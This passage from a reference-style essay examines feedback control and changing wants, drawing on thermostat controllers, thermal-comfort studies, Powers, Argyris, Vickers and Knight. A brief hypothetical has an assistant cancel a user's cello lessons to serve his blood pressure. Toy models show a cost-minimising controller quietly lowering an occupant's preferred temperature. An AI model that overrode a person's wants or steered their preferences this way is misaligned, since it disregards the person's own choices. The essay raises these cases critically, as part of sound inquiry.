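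The defender will find Tom's next behaviour harder to explain. The homeostat stops searching once its needles are within their limits, but Tom practises more when his blood pressure is normal, and becomes dissatisfied with playing that pleased him a year ago. When he strains his wrist, he waits six weeks for it to heal and goes back to the cello instead of switching to the choir. The defender could add "playing the cello well" to the list of Tom's needs, but if every new want can add a need, the needs are no longer fixed.

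Stefano Franchi argued that Ashby's work leads to a view of living systems as passive, "sleeping" machines. *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive* replies that living systems must be active to stay within their limits, and that Ashby was studying adaptivity rather than autonomy. This seems right, since Tom's heart and lungs keep working while he sits still. But their work keeps him within the limits he already had, and does not explain why he now has a higher standard for his playing.

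Ashby was cautious about extending his criterion this far. He asked whether we must call the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes better adapted than Archimedes, and answered that the question was not easy and that he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures. Bodily needs may not be entirely fixed either. In *Homeostasis and Health*, Bich and Menatti (2025) criticise the use in medicine of the idea that homeostasis means keeping variables stable within a narrow range, and argue for viewing health as adaptive change.

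Even if every want began as a means to a bodily need, a controller should not necessarily serve the need instead of the want. Suppose an assistant worked out that Tom plays the cello because it lowers his blood pressure, cancelled his lessons and ordered him a pill that lowers it just as much. Tom would have good reason to complain, even though there would be no error in his essential variables.

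## Room thermostats and the temperature people come to want

For decades, heating engineers have asked people how warm they feel while measuring the air around them. The temperature people want is therefore one of the few preferences that has been measured extensively, and it can be compared directly with the temperature a controller supplies.

### A thermostat that counts discomfort in dollars

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Colorado fitted a former schoolhouse near Boulder with more than 75 sensors, hoping the house would learn to run itself. *The Neurothermostat*, by Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier, describes the house's heating controller, which switches a gas furnace on and off.

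In Mozer's *The Neural Network House*, the resident expressed discomfort by changing the set point on a control panel. Mozer rejected a design that would learn which temperatures she chose at which times and reproduce them, because it would take no account of energy costs. Someone who turns the dial to 22.5 °C when she gets home has not shown that she would pay to keep the empty house at 22.5 all afternoon, or that she would refuse 21.5 for a smaller bill. Mozer treated a manual correction as a sign that the house had failed to meet a need, gave that failure a price, and added it to the price of gas. *Catch My Drift?*, by Clear, Friday and colleagues, describes another weakness of copying settings, found in commercial devices such as the Nest thermostat. These devices have trouble inferring why someone changed the temperature, so they can produce over-complex schedules that don't necessarily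 save energy.

The Neurothermostat minimises the average of energy cost plus "misery", both in dollars. When the house is empty, misery is zero. When someone is at home, the cost per day is

$$m = \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\ |s-T|-1)^2}{25}$$

where $s$ is the set point, $T$ is the indoor temperature, and the first degree of deviation is free. To choose $\alpha$, Mozer and colleagues estimated how many hours of work a person would lose by spending a day in a home 5 °C colder than she wanted, and multiplied by a wage of $28 an hour. If she would lose one hour, a room 3 °C too cold costs about 19 cents an hour in misery, and if she would lose three, 56 cents. Running the furnace costs 71 cents an hour.

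Every ten minutes, the controller considers the possible on-off sequences for the next two hours. For each, it predicts the temperature and the chance that someone will be home. It carries out the first step of the cheapest sequence and then plans again.

In simulations using eight months of records of when the resident was home, this cost $6.77 a day, compared with $7.85 for a constant 22.5 °C and $8.12 for a timer that lowered the temperature during usual working hours. At the higher price for discomfort, the figures were $7.05, $7.85 and $9.74. Mozer and colleagues caution that these totals combine discomfort and energy, and that switching the furnace off would save the most energy. The simulation also calculated the resident's discomfort from their formula, so it cannot show whether a real resident would have been happier.

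For simplicity, the set point stayed at 22.5 °C throughout. But the house's design allowed for changing preferences, because one component selected the set point and another determined how to reach it. If the resident came to want 21 °C, only the first component would need to relearn.

Like her preferred temperature, the amount she is willing to pay for comfort can change. In *AdaHeat*, Panagopoulos, Alam and colleagues (2015) criticise the Neurothermostat for converting discomfort into money at a fixed rate, since the rate varies between people and over time, for example with their health or how much money they have. Someone who loses her job may still like 22.5 °C best but want a colder house to save money. The AdaHeat controller has a single weight for comfort against cost, which the user can adjust in small steps until she is satisfied.

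More recent controllers of this kind have run in occupied houses. According to ACHR News' *Predictive heat pump thermostat could reduce energy bills*, a house at Purdue University used 19 per cent less energy during a 40-day test of predictive control than in a comparable period of an earlier winter. *Humidity-Aware Model Predictive Control for Residential Air Conditioning* (2024) estimates annual energy cost savings of 22 to 31 per cent, based on a heating study and cooling tests in the same house. Learning while the heating is in use is still difficult. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning reduces the engineering work but brings problems with accuracy and robustness.

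The Purdue team judged comfort both by a formula that estimates when typical people would feel uncomfortable and by short surveys of the occupants. If the occupants got used to a cooler house, their survey answers would improve while the formula's estimate stayed the same.

### What office workers find comfortable

Researchers in "adaptive thermal comfort" study whether people get used to different temperatures. De Dear and Brager (1998), in *Developing an adaptive model of thermal comfort and preference*, assembled about 21,000 sets of answers and measurements from 160 buildings on four continents, in places as different as Bangkok, Athens and Michigan.

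Office workers had rated how they felt from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot) while researchers recorded the temperature, humidity and air speed around them and estimated the insulation of their clothes. For each building, de Dear and Brager fitted a straight line relating the average rating to the indoor temperature. The building's neutral temperature was the one at which the line crossed zero. For example, if people in one office averaged −0.5 at 22 °C and +0.5 at 26 °C, its neutral temperature would be 24 °C. De Dear and Brager then compared these temperatures with the weather outside.

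In buildings where people could open the windows and there was no air conditioning, the relationship was strong. De Dear and Brager (2002), in *Thermal comfort in naturally ventilated buildings*, give the fitted line as

$$T_{\text{comfort}} = 0.31\,T_{\text{outdoor}} + 17.8$$

where $T_{\text{outdoor}}$ is the average outdoor temperature. The comfortable indoor temperature is therefore 20.9 °C when it averages 10 °C outside, and 27.1 °C when it averages 30 °C. They estimated that 80 per cent of occupants would accept temperatures within 3.5 °C of the line. In centrally air-conditioned buildings, the comfortable temperature varied by less than 2 °C across outdoor climates spanning about 40 °C.

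Parkinson, de Dear and Brager (2020), in *Nudging the Adaptive Thermal Comfort Model*, repeated the analysis on 60,321 records from a newer database. For naturally ventilated buildings, they found a similar slope, 0.28, and a higher intercept, 19.7. At an outdoor average of 20 °C, the old line gives 24.0 °C and the new one 25.3 °C. Much of the increase may come from the larger number of Asian buildings, where neutral temperatures were one or two degrees higher than in Western buildings in comparable climates. The slope also varies with climate. When Toe and Kubota (2013) split the original database by climate, they found slopes of about 0.6 in both hot-humid and hot-dry places.

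In the newer study, the average temperature inside each building accounted for 96 to 98 per cent of the variation in neutral temperature, compared with 31 to 53 per cent for outdoor temperature. The pattern was the same with and without air conditioning. This means people in both warm and cool offices tended to say they felt about right.

### Clothes, expectations and changed wants

A worker who takes off her jacket in July can be comfortable in a warmer room without any change in what she wants. Only her situation has changed, like that of someone who no longer wants breakfast because he has eaten.

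De Dear and Brager estimated how much of the pattern such adjustments explain. They used a formula by the Danish engineer Ole Fanger that predicts how warm people will feel from the air around them, their clothing and their activity. Clothing and air speed explained the whole relationship with outdoor climate in air-conditioned buildings, but only half of it in naturally ventilated ones. Parkinson and colleagues, using a different index that also includes humidity, attribute about a third of the effect to such physical factors.

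De Dear and Brager think the rest is probably psychological, with people's expectations shifting with experience. They reached this conclusion by elimination and did not measure expectations directly. Fanger and his colleague Jørn Toftum suggested instead that researchers had overestimated how much heat office workers in hot places produce, and that lowering the estimates by 10 per cent would largely remove the discrepancy. De Dear and Brager replied that the correction would have to be twice as large in a typical tropical building. In cool climates, the same explanation would require people to produce far more heat than usual for the same desk work. Their reply answers the objection fairly well, but it doesn't rule out other unmeasured differences.

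Laboratory experiments give more reason to doubt that living in a hot climate simply replaces one preferred temperature with another. When Fanger let people control the temperature of a test chamber, winter swimmers, workers from a refrigerated storeroom and long-term residents of the tropics all chose roughly the same temperature. De Dear got similar results in Singapore. Perhaps the change is in the temperature people expect and accept in a particular building.

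The temperature people prefer can also differ slightly from the one that feels neutral. In air-conditioned buildings, people in very cold climates preferred to be about a degree warmer than neutral, and people in hot climates about a degree cooler.

The close match between neutral and indoor temperatures is also hard to interpret because people in a naturally ventilated office open the windows when they are hot, so their preferences partly shape the room's temperature as well as being shaped by it. The analysis also compares buildings and does not follow the same workers from one climate to another. It gives good evidence that a single constant set point would be wrong for much of the world, but only indirect evidence that any particular person has come to want a different temperature.

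### A preference that drifts by itself

Suppose a person's preferred temperature $p$ rises by 0.3 °C an hour, for reasons unrelated to the thermostat. Suppose also that the room temperature $T$ moves toward $p$ at a rate of 3 per hour times the gap between them, so the room warms at 3 °C an hour when the gap is 1 °C and at 1.5 °C an hour when the gap is 0.5 °C.

As with the pursuer whose target moves away at a steady speed, the gap settles where both move equally fast. The room warms at 0.3 °C an hour when the gap is

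$$\frac{0.3}{3} = 0.1\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

Engineers call this the tracking lag. It equals the target's speed divided by the controller's response rate, so doubling that rate would halve the lag. A drift of 0.3 °C an hour is very quick for a preference. If the average outdoor temperature rises by 15 °C over four months, the comfortable temperature on de Dear and Brager's line rises by 4.65 °C, or about 0.0016 °C an hour. The lag would then be about 0.0005 °C, which is too small for anyone to feel.

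So change alone does not make feedback control fail. But this calculation assumes that the controller can read $p$ at every moment, when usually it has only occasional corrections. *Preference Adaptation*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, addresses a similar problem in a delivery robot that weighs speed, safety and privacy. If the user objects to a route through a private room, the system looks for the weights closest to the old ones whose best route respects the objection. This relies on people's preferences changing in small steps. A resident with the flu may go from wanting 19 °C to wanting 23 °C in an afternoon, and a controller that assumes small steps would be slow to follow. How well any system can learn preferences while they drift is a question for the formal models of alignment.

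### A preference that moves towards the room

The research on offices is based on the "adaptive principle", which Buildings & Cities, a website on the built environment, summarises: people who are uncomfortable adapt themselves, their building or both until they are comfortable again. If adapting themselves includes changing what they want, the room's temperature and the temperature they prefer may move towards each other.

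A toy model with invented rates shows what follows. The room closes on the preference at a rate of 3 per hour, as before, and the preference closes on the room at a rate of 1:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = 3(p-T), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = 1(T-p)$$

The room starts at 16 °C and the person wants 22. The gap of 6 °C closes from both ends. Because the room moves three times as fast, it covers three quarters of the distance, or 4.5 °C, and the preference covers the remaining 1.5. They meet at

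$$\frac{1 \times 16 + 3 \times 22}{4} = 20.5\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

After an hour, the gap has shrunk to 0.11 °C. A thermostat that measures only error would indicate complete success, and the person would agree that the room is comfortable, although it is 1.5 °C colder than she wanted at the start.

The final temperature depends on the room's starting temperature. If the room had started at 12 °C, its temperature and her preferred temperature would have met at 19.5 °C, and if it had started at 28 °C, they would have met at 23.5 °C. An ordinary thermostat set to 22 °C brings the room to 22 °C from any of these starting temperatures. In the toy model, any temperature can be the resting point, so reaching zero error is very weak evidence of which temperature was best for her.

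Real people's preferences don't move a quarter of the way towards the room temperature in an hour, and any adjustment would presumably take weeks. People may also have a lasting tendency to prefer a certain temperature, as the chamber experiments suggest. If we add even a weak pull on $p$ back towards 22, the room and the preference both end up at 22, because at any other shared temperature the pull would still be moving her preference. The controller's influence would then be temporary, at least as long as its only aim was to match her current preference.

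### Saving energy by changing the occupant

A controller that also saves energy has a reason to keep influencing her. This example uses the version without the lasting pull, but the controller sets the room's temperature directly, and it is 0 °C outside. The hourly penalty is 1 unit per degree of heating, plus the square of the gap between the room's temperature and the temperature she currently wants.

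While she wants 22 °C, the temperature with the lowest total penalty for the next hour is 21.5 °C, with 21.5 units for heating and 0.25 for discomfort. That would be a reasonable compromise if her preference stayed fixed, but in the toy model it moves towards the room temperature. Each time the controller settles half a degree below what she wants, she comes to want a slightly lower temperature. After eight hours she wants 18 °C and the room is at 17.5 °C. The discomfort penalty is still 0.25, but the heating penalty is 4 units an hour lower. The controller changed her preference without planning to, by choosing the temperature with the lowest total penalty at each moment.

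A controller that planned ahead could do it faster by setting the room to 18 straight away and waiting for her to get used to it. Her discomfort would add up to 8 units in total, while heating would cost 4 units an hour less than keeping her comfortable at 22. The heating savings would match the total discomfort after about two hours and keep growing after that. Nothing in the formula makes 18 a natural stopping point, either.

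By her original preference, a room at 17.5 °C is 4.5 °C too cold, so discomfort adds 20.25 units an hour and the total is 37.75, much worse than the 21.75 for the compromise at 21.5 °C. We could remove the incentive by always measuring discomfort from 22 °C, but then the controller would also fail to adjust if she came to prefer 18 °C for reasons of her own. To treat the two cases differently, it would need information about what caused the change, which the temperature record doesn't contain.

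The lighting in Mozer's house was a mild, real example of this. To save electricity, the controller occasionally "tested" the resident with a dimmer setting than the one it estimated was best. If she did not complain, it lowered its estimate of the cost of that setting, and eventually the dimmer setting could become the preferred one. This is a sensible way to find out that someone never needed so much light, but she might also not complain because she had got used to the dimness or grown tired of correcting the house.

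Clear and colleagues tried to get people to accept cooler rooms. They replaced the radiator controls of eight students at Lancaster University for about 50 days in the winter of 2013. The new system began near each room's usual temperature and lowered its target by 0.2 °C a day, unless the room had missed the target the day before or was already down to 16 °C. A student could press a button to raise the target by 3 °C for 90 minutes, but could not choose a permanent temperature. The researchers told the students that the automatic setting would respond more to conditions such as the weather while keeping them comfortable, and did not explicitly mention saving energy or getting them to adapt.

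The radiators ran for less time in every room, which suggested an average energy saving of 42 per cent. All eight students wore more layers indoors, and at least four reported some discomfort from the changes in temperature. The extra clothes show that the students coped with cooler rooms, but not that they came to want them. Some of the saving may have come from less airing, since the students who had aired their rooms most kept their windows open for less time.

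There is a good case for trying to widen the range of temperatures people accept. Parkinson and colleagues cite estimates that each extra degree between the heating and cooling set points cuts an office's energy use for heating, cooling and ventilation by roughly 7 to 15 per cent, and they propose that buildings shift their set points gradually with the weather and the seasons. De Dear and Brager think that people who live in air-conditioned spaces all year come to expect cool, uniform temperatures and become critical of anything else. If they are right, a manager who keeps an office at 22 °C all year is also influencing people's preferences, and the set point satisfies a preference that it helped to produce.

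## Control systems that reset their own targets

A thermostat can hold an office at the 22 °C its manager chose, but it cannot evaluate her choice. The torpedo could not evaluate its target either, and Ashby's homeostat could change its own connections but not the limits within which it kept its variables. People do question their goals, so this seems to be a basic defect in feedback as a model of human purposes.

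William Powers, who trained as a physicist and electrical engineer, arranged feedback loops in a hierarchy so that one loop sets another's target. Chris Argyris, who studied organisations, asked how the members of a firm could learn to question its targets. Geoffrey Vickers, a British lawyer and administrator, thought it was a mistake to describe most human activity as the pursuit of goals.

### Loops that set the targets of other loops

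*Feedback: Beyond Behaviorism* (Powers, 1973) describes a rat that has learned to press a lever when a light comes on. The rat moves left or right depending on which side of the lever it starts from, so the same light leads to opposite movements, yet the lever goes down every time. This was hard to explain for behaviourism, the school of psychology that treated behaviour as responses to stimuli. Powers concluded from it that animals vary their actions to keep what they perceive close to an internal set point. His approach became known as perceptual control theory.

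Feedback control leaves open the question of where the set point comes from. Psychologists who looked at an engineer's diagram of a control system often mistook the arrow marked "input" for a stimulus. Powers (1993), in *The Dispute Over Control Theory*, points out that it is a reference input, which the user of the system sets. A driver sets a car's cruise control with buttons, but Cziko (2000), in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, observes that the human driver has no such buttons. If his passenger asks him to slow down, he may speed up to annoy her, so his target speed has to come from inside him.

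Powers proposed that a loop's set point comes from another loop. He imagines a soldier standing at attention with his arm straight down. A sideways force of one kilogram would raise a limp arm by about 30 degrees, but the soldier's arm moves by only one degree, so he is evidently holding it in place. An officer then orders him to point at a passing helicopter. The arm still resists a brief push, but over several seconds it swings slowly to follow the aircraft. Powers proposed that the loop keeping the finger on the helicopter does this by changing the set point of the loop that holds the arm still. If it moved the arm directly, the lower loop would oppose the movement.

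Cziko suggests a two-person demonstration that supports the idea that a higher control loop sets the target of a lower one. One person holds out her arm and is told to drop it to her side as soon as she feels the other push down on it. She resists the push for a fraction of a second, even though she means to move her arm in the same direction. The lower loop senses the push first and opposes it before the higher loop has had time to change the target.

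### A dinner party at three levels

Powers thought higher control systems set the targets of lower ones, all the way up to a person's idea of herself. In Cziko's example, a woman in San Francisco flies to New York to see her sick son because she sees herself as a good mother. Her aim of visiting him sets the targets for getting a ticket, phoning a travel agent and pressing the buttons on her phone.

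A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows how an error at one level changes the target at the level below. Ruth is having friends to dinner and wants to be a good host, which tonight means keeping them neither cold nor hot. On the scale heating researchers use, from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot), her target is 0. She judges her guests to be at −1, or slightly cool. Her hosting loop raises the dining room's target temperature by 2 °C per point of discomfort, from 19 to 21 °C.

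The room loop now has an error of 2 degrees. It cannot heat anything directly, so it raises the target for the hall dial from 20 to 21. The dining room is always a degree colder than the hall, so the thermometer on the table stops at 20. The room loop then raises the dial's target to 22, and the thermometer reaches 21. The dial loop compares the pointer's position with its target and turns Ruth's hand until they match, pressing harder if the knob sticks. At ten o'clock the guests start dancing and appear to be at +1.5. The hosting loop lowers the room's target by 3 degrees to 18, and the room loop lowers the dial's target to 19.

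Ruth wanted 19, 21 and 18 degrees in one evening. A controller given only those numbers would register two changes of preference, and after each one it would treat the temperature she had just been enjoying as an error. But her aim as a host did not change. This gives the defender of fixed targets a better argument than the one from bodily needs, because the unchanging target can be social, such as looking after one's friends.

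Even body temperature, the standard example of a fixed bodily need, has a set point that moves. Cziko explains that in a fever, some higher system raises the set point, which helps the immune system. A patient whose set point has risen from 37 to 39 °C shivers and asks for blankets at 38 °C, although she is warmer than usual. When the fever breaks, her set point returns to 37 °C, and she sweats at 38 °C. How the body changes the set point was not fully clear when Cziko wrote.

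Two higher loops can also set different targets for the same lower loop. If Ruth's wish to save on heating calls for 18 degrees while her guests need 21, and both have equal influence, the room will settle at 19.5, 1.5 degrees from each target. Cziko describes this as being "of two minds". A still higher loop could resolve the conflict by setting how much weight saving money gets when friends are visiting, but that loop needs a target too.

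### A cursor held between two lines

Powers wrote computer programs so people could test the theory on themselves. In one, the participant uses a mouse to keep a cursor between two lines while the program pushes the cursor up and down. The participant sees the cursor but not the pushes. In a run of about 30 seconds that Cziko reports, the correlation between the pushes and the hand's movements was −0.996, where −1 would mean the hand mirrored the pushes perfectly. The correlation between the hand's movements and the cursor's was only 0.179.

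In Powers's own loop, the cursor's error is what moves the hand, so Cziko goes slightly too far in taking the low figure as strong evidence that the sight of the cursor did not directly cause the hand's movements. The figure does show that influence runs both ways at once. The hand keeps removing the errors that move it, and one-way cause and effect describes that poorly.

In a second program, Cziko adjusted a simulated control loop until it behaved like him at the same task. The correlation between his behavior and the model's was 0.986, far higher than is usual in psychology. But he tested only himself, in one run, with a model he had tuned to fit. The result is good evidence that a feedback loop can describe how people keep to a target they already have. It has little bearing on how they get a target, because the instructions on the screen supplied this one.

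Powers's test for the controlled variable uses the same logic to find out what someone's target is. The tester disturbs something and sees whether the person resists. If we think Mr Smith is walking for exercise, we can offer him a lift. If he accepts, we were probably wrong. The test can be hard to apply even to simple goals. In a game Powers devised, one player arranges four coins to satisfy a secret rule, such as three in a straight line, and the other moves coins to see which changes the first player corrects. The second player may make many moves without guessing the rule, despite seeing everything the first player does.

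### Reorganisation and Lindsay's objections

If Ruth's friends stop accepting her invitations, no change to the target will help. Powers therefore proposed a process, which he called reorganisation, that changes what the control loops perceive, how strongly they respond and which lower loops they use. It begins when failed control pushes certain bodily variables, such as hunger or pain, outside their limits. The connections then change at random, faster when the total error is larger, and stop changing when the error is gone. Powers adapted the idea from Ashby's homeostat, a machine that tries new connections at random until its needles settle.

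Reorganisation could leave Ruth with a different idea of hospitality, in which conversation matters more than warmth, or with no wish to entertain at all. Either outcome would end the process if it relieved whatever bodily strain had started it.

In *Behaving Man*, a review of Powers's book for the journal *Science*, the psychologist Robert Lindsay (1974) found this the weakest part of the theory. He called random change guided by a few critical variables a "perennial favorite" and asked readers to consider how many ways a hundred billion neurons can be arranged into nine levels of control. Powers had also suggested that the brain might send test signals through its loops and judge the effects, but the only standard he offered for judging them was stability, which Lindsay thought insufficient. A person could become stable without getting better at what they were trying to do. The theory also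 did not indicate how long reorganisation takes or how it would promote a person's higher goals.

Powers later changed the search to work like a bacterium's, which keeps swimming in one direction while food becomes more plentiful and turns at random when food becomes scarcer. This is much faster than trying arrangements blindly, so it partly answers the complaint about numbers, but it does not address the complaint about higher goals.

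Lindsay also thought the model became much less credible at about the sixth of its nine levels. The lower levels deal with things like muscle tension, limb position and walking. The eighth deals with principles such as honesty, and the ninth with whole systems such as physics or the Los Angeles Dodgers. He noted that by then the book no longer mentions subtracting one signal from another. He wanted to see someone build a walking robot to this plan. Powers produced a simulated arm in which three visual loops set the targets for three joint loops, and it keeps its fingertip on a moving object without calculating any angles in advance. That supports the lower levels, but being a good host presumably belongs near the top, where nobody has comparable evidence.

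Lindsay praised the book's account of memory, and in a 2015 letter he recalled that when he reviewed the book, he had felt Powers's work was misunderstood and undervalued.

### A thermostat that asks why it is set at 68 degrees

Argyris described what he called double-loop learning in a 1977 *Harvard Business Review* article. His standard example of single-loop learning is a thermostat that keeps a room at 68 °F (20 °C) by turning the heat on and off, because it corrects errors without evaluating its target. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (1982), he wrote that double-loop learning would be "the thermostat questioning its order". The political scientist Karl Deutsch had made a similar distinction in the 1960s. His "goal-changing feedback" alters the internal arrangements that gave a system its original goal, so that the system adopts a new one.

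Argyris and his colleague Donald Schön described people as trying to keep certain "governing variables" within acceptable limits. When a plan fails, people can look for another plan that respects the same limits, or they can examine the limits. Argyris mainly wanted to understand why they so rarely examine the limits. He described a large newspaper whose top managers treated their dealings with each other as contests to win. Most of them insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would solve the problem. A year after the newspaper adopted both, some errors had disappeared, but the harder ones were now hidden in the new system, and even the managers who had most opposed discussing the rivalry admitted that it was as strong as before.

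Argyris attributed this to a set of habits that people in organisations share, which he named Model I. They try to control the situation alone, to win, to avoid showing negative feelings and to save face. Subordinates who expect unfair treatment withhold information or doctor it before passing it to their managers. The managers then tighten their monitoring, which gives subordinates more reason to hide things. People are least likely to ask questions about the goal itself, because those are the most likely to embarrass someone. Argyris's remedy, Model II, consists of valid information, free and informed choice and a willingness to test one's views in public. According to the online reference work *Chris Argyris*, he and Schön wanted an outside adviser to help the members map their problem, test the map against the organisation's history and try out solutions before adopting one.

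Double-loop learning opens an organisation's goals to discussion, but it doesn't supply a way to tell whether a new goal is better than the old one. Argyris and Schön wrote that an organisation can resolve a clash between its norms by giving them new priorities or weights. Suppose a bakery wants to fill every order by six in the morning and never sell a burnt loaf, but cannot do both. Open discussion might reveal that the bakers have been hiding burnt loaves at the bottom of the crates. The owner would still have to decide how many late orders to accept to avoid selling one burnt loaf, and the theory gives her no way to measure that. The evidence for the theory is also less independent than one would like, since Argyris and his associates did most of the research.

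A control system that resets its own target usually chooses the new one by a higher-level objective that stays fixed. Argyris gave the thermostat example its best-known form in *Teaching Smart People How to Learn*, where the device asks "Why am I set at 68 degrees?" and then considers whether another temperature might heat the room more economically. If everyone in the room is comfortable from 66 to 70 degrees, it should choose 66. That is an improvement, but the thermostat reached it by comparing comfort with cost, without questioning either. The heating controller in Mozer's Colorado schoolhouse made a similar comparison every ten minutes. Argyris and Schön define learning as double-loop if it changes underlying norms and objectives. The thermostat meets that definition if its objective is the temperature setting, but the objective it uses to choose that setting stays fixed, as the setting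 does in an ordinary thermostat.

### Standards that change with use

Vickers objected to the concept of a goal itself, because a goal in ordinary speech is something one reaches and then has, and much of what people care about is not like that. Two business partners, a pairing he mentions, never finish being partners; they maintain a relationship within limits that both can accept. He used the term "appreciative system" for the concepts and values through which people see their situation and judge whether it is acceptable. Judging a situation also changes the standards used in the next judgement. *Insights into Appreciation and Learning Systems* reports that Vickers developed the idea to make sense of his own experience, including his time on boards and committees.

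Vickers's own life supplies an example. He recalled growing up before the First World War in an England that took stability for granted and believed in progress as a self-regulating process of betterment. In a 1978 interview on The Open University's website, he said that almost the opposite had become clear: in any system, no one element can keep growing without limiting itself, reversing itself or bringing the whole system down.

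Suppose a town council sees traffic growth as good and expects 5 per cent a year. If traffic grows by only 2 per cent, the council is disappointed and widens a road. At 5 per cent a year, traffic doubles in about 14 years. During that time the members hear about noise, houses in the way of the ring road, and a school whose pupils can no longer walk there. They judge each case separately, but each judgement makes them slightly more likely to notice the next problem. By the end, they are relieved when growth is 2 per cent and disappointed when it is 5 per cent. The figures still measure the same thing, but the sign of the error has changed without the council ever deciding to change it.

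In the interview, Vickers says that people keep or drop a view depending on how well it fits the rest of their "field of understanding". The council's belief in growth became harder to hold alongside everything else the members had come to think, rather than failing a test against some higher target.

Vickers's account may be closer to feedback control than his vocabulary suggests. A thermostat never finishes keeping a room at 20 degrees either, and Powers had argued that good control systems are "goal-maintaining" rather than goal-seeking. The important difference is that the partners' sense of fair dealing shifts as they deal with each other, whereas running the heater does not change a thermostat's set point. In his sympathetic account, *Systems Theory and Management Thinking*, Checkland holds that appreciative systems enrich goal-seeking models of organisations rather than replace them.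 This seems right, because the partners still have to meet goals such as delivering an order on time. Vickers's account gains realism but loses precision, because he does not say how much one judgement changes a standard, or in which direction. It is therefore hard to imagine an observation that would count against it.

### What sets the highest target?

If every target comes from a higher one, the source of the highest still needs explaining. Powers reasonably left this open when he described a single loop, since one can explain how a soldier keeps his arm up without knowing why he enlisted. For the whole person, he held that the highest reference levels are inherited and tied to reorganisation.

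Powers's view stops the regress at a top level whose criterion is fixed. Cziko adds that to explain such targets we have to look beyond the individual to evolution, which explains, for example, why a robin looks for worms and a finch for seeds. Natural selection has no set point of its own, so it can explain how one arose without requiring a further target above it. This accounts for where the top-level goals come from, but the original objection was that a feedback system cannot question its goal, and on Powers's view that remains true of the goals at the top.

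People also probably don't always treat their inherited limits as final. A hunger striker's hunger stays far outside its limits for weeks. According to the theory, her control loops should reorganise faster and faster until she eats. Some strikers do give in, but others continue until they die, and they do not seem to regard their purpose as mistaken.

Even blind variation depends on a fixed criterion at the top level to determine which variations survive. Random changes need no target, but something has to stop them. In the homeostat they stop when the needles are within their limits, and in reorganisation they stop when hunger or pain is within inherited limits. Without such a criterion, the variations would continue forever and a person's aims would drift, and no change in them could be a mistake or an improvement.

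Vickers's approach suggests a circle of standards, in which each depends on the others and none is highest. Ruth might feel that she owes her friends 10 hours of company a week but can spare only 4 from her work. Each invitation makes her reconsider both figures. If her sense of what she can spare shifts three times as much as her sense of what she owes, the two eventually agree at 8.5 hours. If it shifts a third as much, they agree at 5.5.

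Agreement among Ruth's standards could count as a fixed criterion in the broad sense of the term, since "reduce the conflict among your standards" is an unchanging rule. But 8.5 hours, 5.5 hours and a Ruth who has decided that she owes her friends nothing would all satisfy it perfectly, much as any temperature would do in the house where the room and the occupant's preference moved towards each other. Vickers would probably not accept that even this rule is fixed, because he thought that a person's idea of what fits with what can change as well. If it can, no criterion inside the system stays fixed. Someone outside could still score Ruth's whole history by a fixed rule, as the proof by Carroll and colleagues allows, but Ruth's standards would not determine which rule to use, so that person would have to choose it.

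The circle is the most lifelike of these replies, I would say, if the author of a reference work may be permitted a judgement, 

because people do revise one aim in the light of another, and Ruth can question any of her standards as long as she does not question all of them at once. Its weakness is that a cult member's standards may agree with each other very well.

Targets can also be changed from outside. A thermostat's target is set entirely this way, by its user, but outside influence on people is less direct. Cziko describes a trick with two rubber bands knotted together, in which one person tries to keep the knot over a coin while another pulls on the far end. By pulling in the right direction, the second person can bring the first person's hand to rest over a different coin. This works only while the first person still wants the knot where it is and doesn't care where his hand goes,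 so the trick changes what he does but not his goal. On Powers's theory, changing the goal itself would require setting off reorganisation, and Lindsay reports that Powers expected sustained attempts at this to end in conflict and eventually revolt.

That seems too gloomy about ordinary upbringing. Ruth may well have learned from her mother what a good host does, without rebelling. But then her criterion is only as fixed as her mother's was, and we can ask where her mother's came from. If her mother has since been to a few of Ruth's parties and begun to think her own were rather stiff, each has influenced the other's criterion.

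## Economists on whether tastes change

Economists usually explain what people do by their wants, their incomes and the prices they face, and they take the wants as given. The economist Frank Knight doubted that they could take wants as given. He argued that a science needs a subject that will "stay put", because otherwise its statements soon stop being true. In *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation*, Knight (1922) called human wants "the most obstinately unknown of all the unknowns" that economists deal with.

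Knight accepted that wants stay fixed for a while. He thought most civilised conduct was like a game of chess. The player acts as if capturing his opponent's pieces were the most valuable thing in life, but he knows that this is not his final end, and it is largely an accident that he sat down to play.

Other economists had already complained that business creates wants. J. M. Clark observed that one department of a firm supplies the desires that the other departments satisfy. Knight made a stronger claim, that wants naturally change and grow, and that an ordinary person chiefly wants "more, and better wants". Maya, for example, would rather watch a film than listen to a string quartet, but she buys a season ticket for chamber music because she wishes she liked it. If only satisfaction mattered, she should be glad that her tastes are cheap, because the best wants would then be, as Knight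 pointed out, the smallest and the easiest to satisfy.

Knight relied on his own observation of ordinary life, and he surely exaggerated how much wants change. Maya, for example, may take milk in her tea for sixty years. But a theory that treats wants as fixed has a problem if the important ones change the way her interest in music does.

Knight argued that we need a standard to call one want better than another, which is a problem for a defender of fixed targets who could propose "acquire better wants" as the target. If we treat that standard as one more given end, we are back to weighing ends against each other, which economists already do. He concluded that judging wants is like literary criticism and has no rules beyond "use good judgment". He also quoted a Professor Tufts, who held that the test of goodness is whether good people approve of something on reflection, and the test of good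 people is whether they choose the good. That may well be true, but nobody could build a controller that calculates an error from it.

### People who choose what to become

James Buchanan, a Nobel laureate who had studied under Knight, took up the idea in his 1979 essay "Natural and Artifactual Man". According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023), he observed that people often want to become somewhat different, for example by losing weight, finishing college or becoming better husbands and wives. They therefore often choose to change their preferences, without fully foreseeing what the change will be like.

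Buchanan also objected to describing education as an investment. An investor puts money aside so that the same person can have a larger income later. In a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Buchanan on Becoming* (2011) reproduces, Buchanan argued that someone who spends time and money on knowledge is investing in becoming a different person, who must have a different utility function. In the same essay, he suggested that people have no well-defined objectives apart from the choices they make. Rizzo (2014) describes choice, on this view, as a process of invention over time rather than a search for the best option within one's limits.

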